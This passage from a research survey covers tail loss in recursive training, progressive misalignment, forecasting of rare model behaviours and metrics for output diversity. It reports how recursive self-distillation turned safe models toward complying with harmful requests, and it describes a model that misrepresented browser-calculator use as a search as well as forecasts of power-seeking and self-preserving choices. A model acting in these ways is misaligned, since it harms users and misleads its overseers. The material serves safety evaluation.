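Suppose the original data contains three copies of a dangerous recipe, three copies of advice for a rare allergic reaction, and thirty copies of a racist joke. In the simple counting model from the previous section, the recipe and the medical advice each have a 60% chance of disappearing within ten generations, while the joke has a 0.6% chance. A developer who wanted to remove the recipe could not rely on this process to do it, and the joke would probably remain.

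Removing training data at random can also make a model more misaligned. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compares several ways of cleaning 1,000 chat conversations that had already passed content moderation. In a multiple-choice test, removing a random half produced more misalignment than any other option, including no filtering, on three of four models. In an automated audit of GPT-4.1, the misalignment score rose by 0.21 after random removal, 0.13 with no filtering and 0.09 with a filter aimed at the conversations most likely to cause harm. These results are only indirect evidence about recursive training, because random removal does not single out rare content.

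Another objection is that a model may need examples of harm to recognise and avoid it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training data.

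With more toxic data, the models became better at detecting toxic text. They also became more likely to write it before any correction, but easier to correct. The table compares toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one test, where lower is better. "Steering" means adjusting the model's internal activity while it writes.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
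| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity together with unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those ideas too. With more examples, toxicity has a more distinct internal representation. On the test in the table, the model trained with toxic data was less toxic under weak steering than the clean model was under strong steering, and it lost less of its ability to predict ordinary text. On a second test, the model trained with toxic data was more toxic, scoring 20.1 against 13.3 for the clean one.

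The benefit of toxic training data has limits. With steering, toxicity was lowest at around 10% toxic data and rose beyond that. The toxic data helped very little when the model was fine-tuned on good examples. Strong steering damaged the model trained with toxic data more than the one trained on clean data. The models were small, and developers should not treat 10% as a recommended amount.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their results differ from these because filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can insult someone without having read any particular document, but it is unlikely to work out an obscure laboratory procedure by itself. They also tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and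 these did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. The distinction fits the evidence so far, but O'Brien and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, and no single experiment has compared the two kinds of content under the same conditions.

Other work on tendencies supports this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems improved alignment more than only removing discussion of badly behaved ones. Even for knowledge, it is hard to decide what to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) favours filtering as the safer option at present, but notes that it is difficult to get right when information has both harmful and legitimate uses.

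Recursive training can also create rare behaviour that was not in the human data, as the invented text in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment shows. A model whose familiar replies become less varied will therefore not necessarily give fewer erratic ones.

### Progressive misalignment

Recursive training can make a rare harmful behaviour common. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) applied recursive self-distillation to models that initially refused harmful requests or answered them safely. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes extra text, such as a comment or an instruction, and the student learns to reply the same way without it. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next round.

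The researchers used a small set of harmful requests and harmless extra text, such as praise. Both starting models, Phi-4 14B and Qwen3 14B, answered all the training requests safely. After repeated rounds, the researchers tested them on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark that did not include the training requests. The table shows how often the models complied. Where the researchers tried several variants, it gives the largest increase.

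| Training | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive, with praise, Phi-4 14B | 26% | 94% |
| Recursive, with praise, Qwen3 14B | 31% | 97% |
| Recursive, with comments from a friendly simulated user, Qwen3 14B | 31% | 64% |
| Recursive, on specially selected harmless requests, Qwen3 14B | 31% | 83% |
| Recursive, with text telling the model not to help | 26–31% | No increase |
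| Same teacher throughout | 26–31% | No increase |
| Plain SFT on the first teacher's safe replies | 26–31% | Slight decrease |

The last two rows are the most informative controls. They used the same safe replies that began the recursive runs, but compliance rose only when the teacher changed along with the student, so those replies alone did not cause the harm. This resembles Wu and colleagues' finding that what happens to a model depends on whether its data can be traced to a stable source.

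A harmful reply can become much more common when each student becomes the next teacher than when the teacher stays fixed. Suppose the extra text multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by 1.5, and the first model gives that reply once in a thousand times. A student of a fixed teacher learns to give it about 1.5 times in a thousand. If each student becomes the next teacher, the increase compounds, and after 17 rounds the model gives the harmful reply about half the time.

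This explains how a small shift can grow, but not why the shift is towards compliance. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the praise to the starting models' prompts, compliance stayed level or fell. They found that the trained models differed from the originals mainly in the first few tokens of a reply, where other researchers have found that safety training has most of its effect. Their initial hypothesis is that the extra text slightly disturbs these tokens and later rounds amplify the disturbance.

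Harmless training requests are not a complete safeguard. Randomly chosen ones did not push the model towards compliance, but the researchers found others that did by searching for those most likely to have that effect. Larger Qwen3 models changed more than smaller ones, with an increase of 64 percentage points for the largest, 32-billion-parameter model. Scores on school mathematics and instruction-following did not decline, so a developer who watched only those tests would have missed the change.

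The headline figures are close to the worst point in each run, because the researchers used a validation set to choose the stage of training with the highest harmful scores. They left out models that produced too much nonsense, and the output eventually broke down if training continued for long enough. A second benchmark, which scores how harmful each reply is, often showed smaller increases. For example, Phi-4's score rose from 4% to at most 21% with the selected harmless requests. The researchers used two model families and did not test whether the effect appears when a developer uses self-distillation to improve a skill such as programming.

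Other forms of self-training have also weakened safety. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), the refusal rates of three models fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of two such methods. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a gradual decline in safety after self-training in every model it tested. These methods differ from self-distillation, so the causes may differ too, but the results make it less likely that the problem is specific to one procedure.

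With progressive misalignment, a harmful behaviour that is rare now may be common after a few more rounds of training, so a low frequency in one benchmark run is weak reassurance. A general diversity score could even rise at first, because the model would give some harmful replies as well as refusals.

### Rare behaviours at deployment scale

A behaviour that appears once in a million replies appears about 1,000 times in a billion, and users already send language models billions of requests a day. A test of 1,000 replies has a 0.1% chance of catching such a behaviour. If the behaviour became ten times rarer, it would still appear about 100 times per billion replies.

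The same calculation applies to rare inputs. If one request in a million describes a particular emergency, a billion requests include about 1,000 from people who need a good answer. Frequency alone is not enough to choose which rare behaviours to protect. An odd turn of phrase and dangerous medical advice may be equally rare, but 1,000 cases of the advice do much more harm.

An average rate also hides how the risk is distributed. "One in a million" could mean that every request carries the same tiny risk, or that one request in a million fails every time. In the second case, anyone who finds that request can repeat the failure at will. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use three measures that separate these cases:

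- Worst-query risk is the highest probability of the behaviour for any one request in a group.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of requests for which that probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one request in the group produces the behaviour when the model answers each request once.

Their method uses a small group of requests to estimate these risks for a much larger one. They measure the probability of the behaviour for each test request, even if the behaviour never appears in an ordinary reply, and then track how the highest probabilities grow as the group gets larger. If p is the highest probability for any request in the group, −log(−log p) tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests.

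For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in requests. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the probability will be 1% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 10% for the worst of 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

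They tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their settings for this measure. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical model did so in 72%. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions.

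These forecasts assume that future requests come from the same population as the test requests, and the experiments extended them by at most a factor of 1,000. The evaluator must also name the behaviour in advance. For most of the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which misses other ways of giving the same information.

Angell and colleagues address that last problem by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, in which harmful replies are more common. They then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives a reply 100 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. They estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples this way, though the method requires access to the model's weights.

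Neither method shows which rare behaviours ordinary users will encounter. To find out, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real ChatGPT conversations with a new model writing the next reply (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They drew on about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

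The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how online tools behaved. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model.

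According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replaying conversations also cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour slightly rarer than that could still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. Replayed conversations are therefore useful for finding unexpected problems, but severe and very rare ones need targeted tests.

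### Which tails to preserve, remove and monitor

An evaluator can sort rare behaviours by asking what would happen if each one disappeared, and what would happen if it became common. Some content will be hard to classify: an extreme political opinion may be both a real minority view and a call for violence, and a filter for abuse may also remove victims' descriptions of it. The evaluator should write down the rule for such cases before testing, because it is too easy to decide that an opinion was harmful after finding that the model has lost it.

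A developer may also want to keep some text in the training data but train the model not to produce it. The evidence from Li and colleagues suggests doing this with some toxic text. Developers have less reason to keep private information in the training data or allow it in replies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing or redacting personal information throughout the pretraining data, along with sexual content and duplicate text.

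The table applies this approach to the main kinds of tail.

| Tail | Type | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual emergencies | Input | Preserve | A wrong answer can cause serious harm, and average scores give these cases little weight. |
| Minority dialects and small languages | Input | Preserve | Their speakers would otherwise get worse answers to ordinary questions. |
| Minority views on disputed questions | Output | Preserve | Real people hold them, and their loss makes opinion look more uniform than it is. |
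| Unusual but correct answers | Output | Preserve | The common answer may be wrong or less useful in a particular case. |
| Detailed knowledge for making biological weapons | Output | Remove on purpose | One accurate reply could do great harm, and filtering can work well for precise knowledge. |
| Private personal information | Output | Remove on purpose | Revealing it harms the person concerned, and the model rarely needs it for other tasks. |
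| Invented facts and sources | Output | Remove on purpose | They add variety without representing anything in the human data. |
| Toxic language | Output | Monitor | Some examples in training may make it easier to suppress, but the model should rarely produce it. |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Output | Monitor | Recursive training can make it common while scores on other tests stay the same. |
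| Deceptive or power-seeking actions | Output | Monitor | Even a very low rate can produce many cases at deployment scale. |
| New behaviours that nobody has classified | Output | Monitor | An evaluator cannot decide whether to preserve or remove them before seeing what they do. |

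## Measuring the diversity of a model's outputs

After deciding which rare behaviours matter, an evaluator has to choose how to score variety. Every metric in this section scores a set of answers that a model gave to one prompt. The metrics differ in what they count as different answers, so the same change in a model's outputs can raise one score and lower another.

### Word counts

The oldest metrics count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The Distinct score divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. It penalises long answers, because common words recur as a text grows. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) therefore introduced expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which compares the number of different tokens, N, with the number that random draws would produce. For a text of C tokens and a vocabulary of V, *The Limits of Automatic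 Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this formula:

EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Suppose a program picks words at random from a list of 1,000. A text of 100 words will contain about 95 different words, and a text of 1,000 words about 632. The Distinct score falls from 0.95 to 0.63 even though the program has not changed. EAD is about 1 for both texts.

The formula assumes all words are equally likely, so the correction is only approximate for real language. EAD also doesn't measure meaning. "The economy will shrink" and "A recession is coming" have no word in common, so they raise the score as much as two unrelated claims would.

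### Embedding distance and the Vendi score

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are, and it is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. The mean embedding distance of a set of answers is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs.

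This average hides how the answers are grouped. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology that estimates the effective number of different answers. For n answers, the calculation has four steps:

1. Make a table with n rows and n columns, where each entry is the similarity between two answers.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the table. They add up to 1, and each measures how much of the set lies along one independent direction.
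4. Calculate exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

Suppose ten answers fall into two unrelated groups, and the answers within each group are identical. Each group produces one eigenvalue equal to its share of the answers, and the other eight eigenvalues are zero. With a 5/5 split, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is exp(0.693), or 2.0 effective answers. With a 9/1 split, they are 0.9 and 0.1, so the score is exp(0.325), or about 1.4.

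The table compares three ways of scoring ten answers. In the fourth row, all ten answers rephrase one idea, and every pair has a similarity of 0.8.

| Ten answers | Mean distance | Vendi score | Number of different ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 9/1 split | 0.20 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 5/5 split | 0.56 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Ten rephrasings of one idea | 0.20 | 2.4 | 1 |
| All unrelated | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10 |

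The mean distance is the same for the 9/1 split and the ten rephrasings. The Vendi score is higher for the rephrasings because their many small differences add up, even though only the 9/1 split contains a truly different answer. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the similarity measure gives rephrasings a value close to 1. Counting ideas avoids this problem but gives the same result for a 9/1 split and a 5/5 split.

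These scores are also weak tests for tail loss. If 97 of 100 answers express one view and three express another, the Vendi score is 1.14, and it falls only to 1.0 when the rare view disappears. The score would not change if the majority and minority views swapped places. Small samples can also miss the rare view. As with rare items in training samples, a 95% chance of seeing it requires a sample large enough to expect about three copies, which here means 100 answers. Anyone who wants to protect a particular view should count it directly and use a diversity score only as a supplement.

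### Contradictions, functional differences and exact matches

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and predicts whether one implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, combined these predictions into a diversity score that correlated highly with human judgements of dialogue. This approach suits opinions because opposing opinions can be worded almost identically. An embedding may place "The tax should rise" and "The tax should fall" close together because they share a topic and most of their words, even though they contradict each other.

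NLI works less well for stories, because two completely different plots usually neither imply nor contradict each other. It also cannot distinguish disagreement from error. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) stopped a reasoning model from working through school mathematics problems before answering. Its NLI diversity score rose from 0.70 to 0.87, while its embedding diversity stayed the same. They attribute the rise to a wider range of wrong answers.

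*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts answers that differ in a way that matters to the user. Two answers are functionally different if someone who has read one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story that keeps the plot and changes only the characters' names does not count as new. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on them. To score a model, they sample ten answers and compare each one with a random member of every group found so far. If none matches, the answer starts a new group. The score is the final number of groups.

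The classifier makes many mistakes. The paper gives its accuracy on 100 test pairs as 79% in one place and 71% in another, and one answer may need several comparisons, each of which could be wrong. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models over many prompts than for deciding whether one model has lost one kind of answer. Across its 1,100 prompts, two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, gave an average of 2.9 and 2.0 functionally different answers out of ten, respectively.

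For short answers, an evaluator can check which strings are identical and record the share of each. *The One-Word Census* uses such answers. When NoveltyBench asked eight people to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, they named seven different winners. Four of the five GPT-4o answers that the paper prints named Maryam Mirzakhani.

Outputs need consistent spacing and capitalization before exact matching. GPT-4o suggested both "Silver Mist" and "Silvermist" as names for a horse, which exact matching would otherwise count as two ideas. Exact matching can also miss that outputs fall within a narrow range. When asked to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, GPT-4o gave 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Four of the five rolls are different numbers, but all five are between 13 and 17.

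### Wider vocabulary, narrower meaning

Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3, a model family with openly released training data. On creative writing prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the reasoning version. Mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective answers to about 2.6. An evaluator who used only EAD would have reported a large gain in diversity.

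One likely reason is that tuning affects wording and ideas differently. A base model often repeats phrases or drifts into formulaic text, which keeps its n-gram count low. A tuned assistant can write fluent, varied prose and still choose the same kind of plot every time. An automatic judge preferred the tuned model's stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so each reader might be happier with a tuned model's story even though different readers would get similar ones. The eye-clinic notes described earlier showed a related pattern, with more distinct words but fewer of the terms doctors needed.

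Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether diversity metrics capture differences in content or only in wording. They asked crowdworkers to write sets of responses with either similar or varied content, and encouraged them to vary the wording in both cases. A metric that tracks only wording cannot distinguish the two kinds of set. Tevet and Berant found a clear gap between automatic metrics and human judgement. They also found that people struggle to rate the diversity of sets of more than ten sentences, which limits how far human ratings can replace automatic ones.

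### Diversity among acceptable answers

Most diversity metrics would give a very high score to a model that wrote random characters, and incoherence can raise real models' scores too. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) report in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* that the smallest Gemma 3 models seemed unusually diverse in Japanese and Basque, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found incoherent strings. In NoveltyBench, the small Llama-3.2-1B gave the largest number of functionally different answers, 6.7 out of ten, but scored only 2.8 on the benchmark's utility measure, which also counts quality. Gemma 2 2B gave 5.7 different answers and scored 4.6 on utility.

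That utility score models a user who, after each answer, has an 80% chance of asking for another. A new answer receives its quality rating from 1 to 10, a repeat scores zero, and later answers count for less because the user is less likely to reach them. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores about 2.2.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines effective semantic diversity as the number of different valid answers divided by the total number of answers. Suppose two models each write 32 programs. Model A writes 10 that run correctly, and all 10 do different things. Model B writes 30 that run correctly, but they do only 15 different things. Model B has the higher effective diversity, 15/32 against 10/32, even though half of its valid programs are duplicates and none of model A's are.

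Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They gave models 108 programming tasks that specified the form of the input but left the purpose open, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they produced identical outputs. Without a quality check, base models often looked more diverse than preference-tuned ones. Preference-tuned models scored higher on effective diversity than both base and SFT models because far more of their programs were valid. Among valid programs, however, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models.

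Effective diversity is the better measure for someone who wants many usable programs. Diversity among valid answers is more informative about tail loss, because an improvement in quality can hide a narrower range of ideas. An evaluator should report both, along with the share of valid answers. The score also depends on the formula. Shypula and colleagues' pairwise version for code counts a valid and an invalid program as different, so 16 broken programs and 16 copies of one working program would score 0.52 out of 1. The simple count would give them 1/32, because they contain only one distinct working program.

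A quality filter can remove minority answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. Reward models and automatic judges agreed less well with the average human rating on answers that divided the raters. Part of this drop may be statistical, since correlations shrink when the answers in a group have similar average ratings. Still, an evaluator who keeps only the answers that a reward model scores highly may remove some people's views before measuring diversity. Criteria such as relevance, coherence and factual accuracy are a safer basis for filtering than predicted popularity.

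### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues claim that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", in which each model repeats itself and different models converge on the same ideas. They drew 26,070 open-ended queries from real ChatGPT conversations and selected 100 for testing. They examined more than 70 models, 25 in detail, and sampled 50 answers per query from each at temperature 1. They then used an OpenAI embedding model to measure the cosine similarity between answers.

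When one model answered the same query repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 for 79% of model-query pairs. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some answers shared whole phrases. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

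The study's best-known example was the request "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of 1,250 answers to two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one based on "time is a river" and a smaller one based on "time is a weaver". They also tried min-p sampling, a method meant to produce more varied text, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reanalysed these claims in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using new answers as well as data that Jiang's team had shared. They object mainly to the comparison with random pairs. Answers to different questions share no topic, so almost any two sensible answers to the same question will look similar by comparison. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time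 as a thief.

Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs in two ways, by clustering embeddings and by asking a language model to label the main idea of each answer. The table compares their results with the figures from the original study. The last row covers all pairs under min-p sampling, whether or not they express the same idea.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
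| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, all pairs in the original study | not given | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. But the original study's pairs still passed that threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the effect is smaller under the fairer comparison but still present. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the study did not measure how similar human answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that often uses the metaphor may be reproducing a human habit.

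The reanalysis showed that the answers had one dominant idea and a tail of rare ones, rather than two clusters. Two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new embeddings, and three clustering methods all found more than two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues then labelled what each of 750 new answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In 2,150 answers from the original team, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

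These labels show extreme concentration, which Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute. The tail of rarer metaphors overstates the variety, because much of it comes from answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the effective number of metaphors was 1.9. The example also favours the hivemind claim, because time was the least varied of 12 topics when Schaeffer and colleagues measured similarity within each model.

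Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each query and found that they came from about 8 models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that this number would be 1 if every model had its own distinct answers, and about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. An average of 8 could reflect either strong convergence or ordinary similarity between answers on one topic, and telling these apart would require knowing what independent writers would produce.

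The two teams also disagree about remedies. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the original paper concluded from the min-p result that developers need to change training. They object that min-p has not been shown to increase diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods that work without retraining. They tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 15 models. The most effective one asked the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery, and it more than tripled one embedding-based measure of variety.

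Prompting clearly changed how the answers were written and made the most common idea less dominant, but the experiment does not establish that it produced more ideas. A language model labelled the ideas, and the most common one fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. NoveltyBench found a stronger effect when users asked for a different answer with the earlier ones still in view. Three models then roughly matched the variety of a group of eight people.

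A more cautious version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the two clusters as visually prominent regions, the random pairs as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline, and training as one part of a broader solution. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the size of the effect.

Davey and colleagues provided part of the missing human comparison in October 2026. For 390 prompts in 13 languages, they had about three answers per prompt from different people and collected 50 from each of 23 open-weight models. Using the same embedding model as the original study, they found an average similarity of 0.657 between two people, 0.750 between two different models and 0.857 between two answers from one model. The fairest comparison is between different people and different models, and the models' answers were still more similar by 0.093.

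The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. To check whether length caused the repetition within models, Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and measured overlap between short runs of characters instead of using embeddings. The gap in repetition between one model's answers and different people's answers barely changed. The team did not repeat the comparison between different models with the other metrics, so the evidence for repetition within a model is stronger than the evidence for similarity between models.

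### What human judges count as similar

The dispute relies on embedding similarity, so it matters how well that measure matches human judgement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (November 2026), Qiu, Hu and colleagues tested this on 90 pairs of answers from Jiang and colleagues' data. Each pair was rated from 1 to 5 by three of the eight annotators. They rated overall similarity first, then rated meaning and form (how an answer is written, including its layout) separately in a second round.

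Both mattered to overall similarity, though meaning mattered more. The table gives the rank correlation between each of four automatic metrics and the ratings of meaning, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Metric | How it compares two answers | Correlation with judged meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | One embedding for each whole answer | 0.417 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest sequence of words in common | 0.525 |
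| BLEU | Shared n-grams | 0.538 |
| Sentence matching | Finds the closest sentence in the other answer, in both directions | 0.606 |

Sentence matching used the same embedding model as the first row, so the difference comes from comparing smaller pieces. A single embedding of a long answer mostly reflects its topic, which two answers to the same prompt share. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but annotators rated its similarity 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. Embedding similarity had no significant correlation with judged similarity of form (0.140). Whether both answers used lists correlated with it much more strongly (0.590).

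With only 90 pairs, each correlation is uncertain by about ±0.15, so the exact ranking of the metrics could change. The researchers had also edited some answers to vary their form while keeping the content. Still, even the best metric left much of the human judgement unexplained, a good reason to check any automatic score against human judgements on a sample of the actual task.

Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models with a normalised similarity score. It equals 1 when answers from different models are as similar as answers from the same model, and 0 when they are as far apart as random pairs. The score was 0.905 for embeddings, 0.805 for sentence matching and 0.341 for BLEU. Models therefore tend to cover similar content in different words, and an evaluator could report strong or weak convergence depending on the metric. The measured trend also depends on the metric, since results from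 embeddings and finer measures moved in opposite directions between 2024 and 2026.

### Choosing a metric for the task

An evaluator should first decide what counts as a different answer for the task, then choose the metric that best matches that definition. The models being compared should produce the same number of answers under the same sampling settings, because a larger sample usually contains more ideas.

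For opinions, the difference that matters is the position each answer takes. If the options are fixed, exact matching gives the share of answers for each position. For free text, people or a checked classifier can first assign each answer to a position. Natural language inference (NLI) can help find opposing answers, but a contradiction may be a mistake rather than a second point of view. The shares then need to be compared with those of real people, since an even spread may be as wrong as a narrow one.

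In creative writing, labelling each output by its central idea is more useful than measuring embedding distance alone. The evaluator should report both the share of the most common idea and the effective number of ideas, because an effective number near two could mean two equally common ideas or one dominant idea and many rare ones. If embeddings are the only practical option, the evaluator should include human answers in the comparison, along with answers to the same prompt that express different ideas.

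Measuring diversity in reasoning involves checking which final answers are correct, then counting the different methods among the correct solutions. Embeddings are poor at distinguishing methods because two methods for solving the same equation share most of their vocabulary. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a classifier trained on mathematical solutions from eight models to judge whether two solutions are equivalent.

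For code, we can measure diversity without another model as judge by running the programs on the same test inputs and comparing their outputs. This works well when the task leaves open what the program should do. But if the task is to sort a list, all correct programs return the same output, and the useful difference is in how they sort it. Karouzos and colleagues compare the syntax trees of correct programs, which represent their structure.

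| Task | What counts as different | Main measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Position on the question | Share of each position, by exact match or labels | A wrong or incoherent answer looks like dissent |
| Creative writing | Central idea or plot | Share of the top idea and effective number of ideas | Varied wording hides a repeated idea |
| Reasoning | Method of solution | Number of methods among correct answers | Different errors look like different methods |
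| Code with an open purpose | Behaviour on test inputs | Number of different valid behaviours | Tests miss rare cases where programs differ |
| Code with a fixed purpose | Structure of the program | Syntax-tree distance among correct programs | Trivial rewrites look like new approaches |

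## Measuring agreement with surveyed human opinion

To judge whether a model's answers are too narrow, too evenly spread or wrong, an evaluator needs to know how people answer the same questions. Opinion surveys already record this.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) turned 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans into OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions with human answers. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) later introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. Many later studies reuse the questions, the scoring method, or both.

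### From survey to score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a survey and a population, such as all adults in one country.
2. Weight the respondents. If people under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the respondents, each of their answers should count double. OpinionQA uses Pew's weights, while GlobalOpinionQA takes the plain share of a country's respondents who chose each option.
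3. Put the questions to the model in the survey's own words. Santurkar and colleagues kept the options in their original order, then repeated the analysis with other orders as a check.
4. Recover the model's distribution over the answers.
5. Calculate the distance between the two distributions for each question, and average over the questions.

Santurkar and colleagues left out the option "Refused" because it has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". They rescaled the other shares to 100% and compared refusals separately. When the last option was a hedge such as "neither", they placed it at the scale's midpoint.

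If the options are ordered, a near miss should cost less than a distant one. Suppose everyone surveyed answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all", but a measure that ignores order scores the two models equally. OpinionQA therefore uses the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. With N ordered options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for a question is:

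1 − W/(N − 1)

Suppose people's answers to a four-option question split 30/40/20/10, and a model always picks the second option. To match the human answers, 30% of the model's probability has to move one step down, 20% one step up and 10% two steps up. W is therefore 0.3 + 0.2 + (2 × 0.1) = 0.7, and the score is 1 − 0.7/3, or about 0.77. For a model that guesses uniformly, W is 0.4 and the score is about 0.87.

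The Jensen-Shannon distance suits options with no natural order. To compute it, an evaluator averages the two distributions, measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each from that average, and takes the square root of the mean of the two divergences. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 to 1. GlobalOpinionQA uses 1 minus this distance as its score for all questions.

The table applies both scores to the example and adds the chance that two answers match, as a measure of spread.

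| Model's answers (humans: 30/40/20/10) | 1 − W/(N − 1) | 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as humans | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Always the second option | 0.77 | 0.37 | 100% |
| Uniform guessing | 0.87 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Human shares in reverse order | 0.73 | 0.65 | 30% |
| Fourth option lost, others in proportion | 0.93 | 0.77 | 36% |

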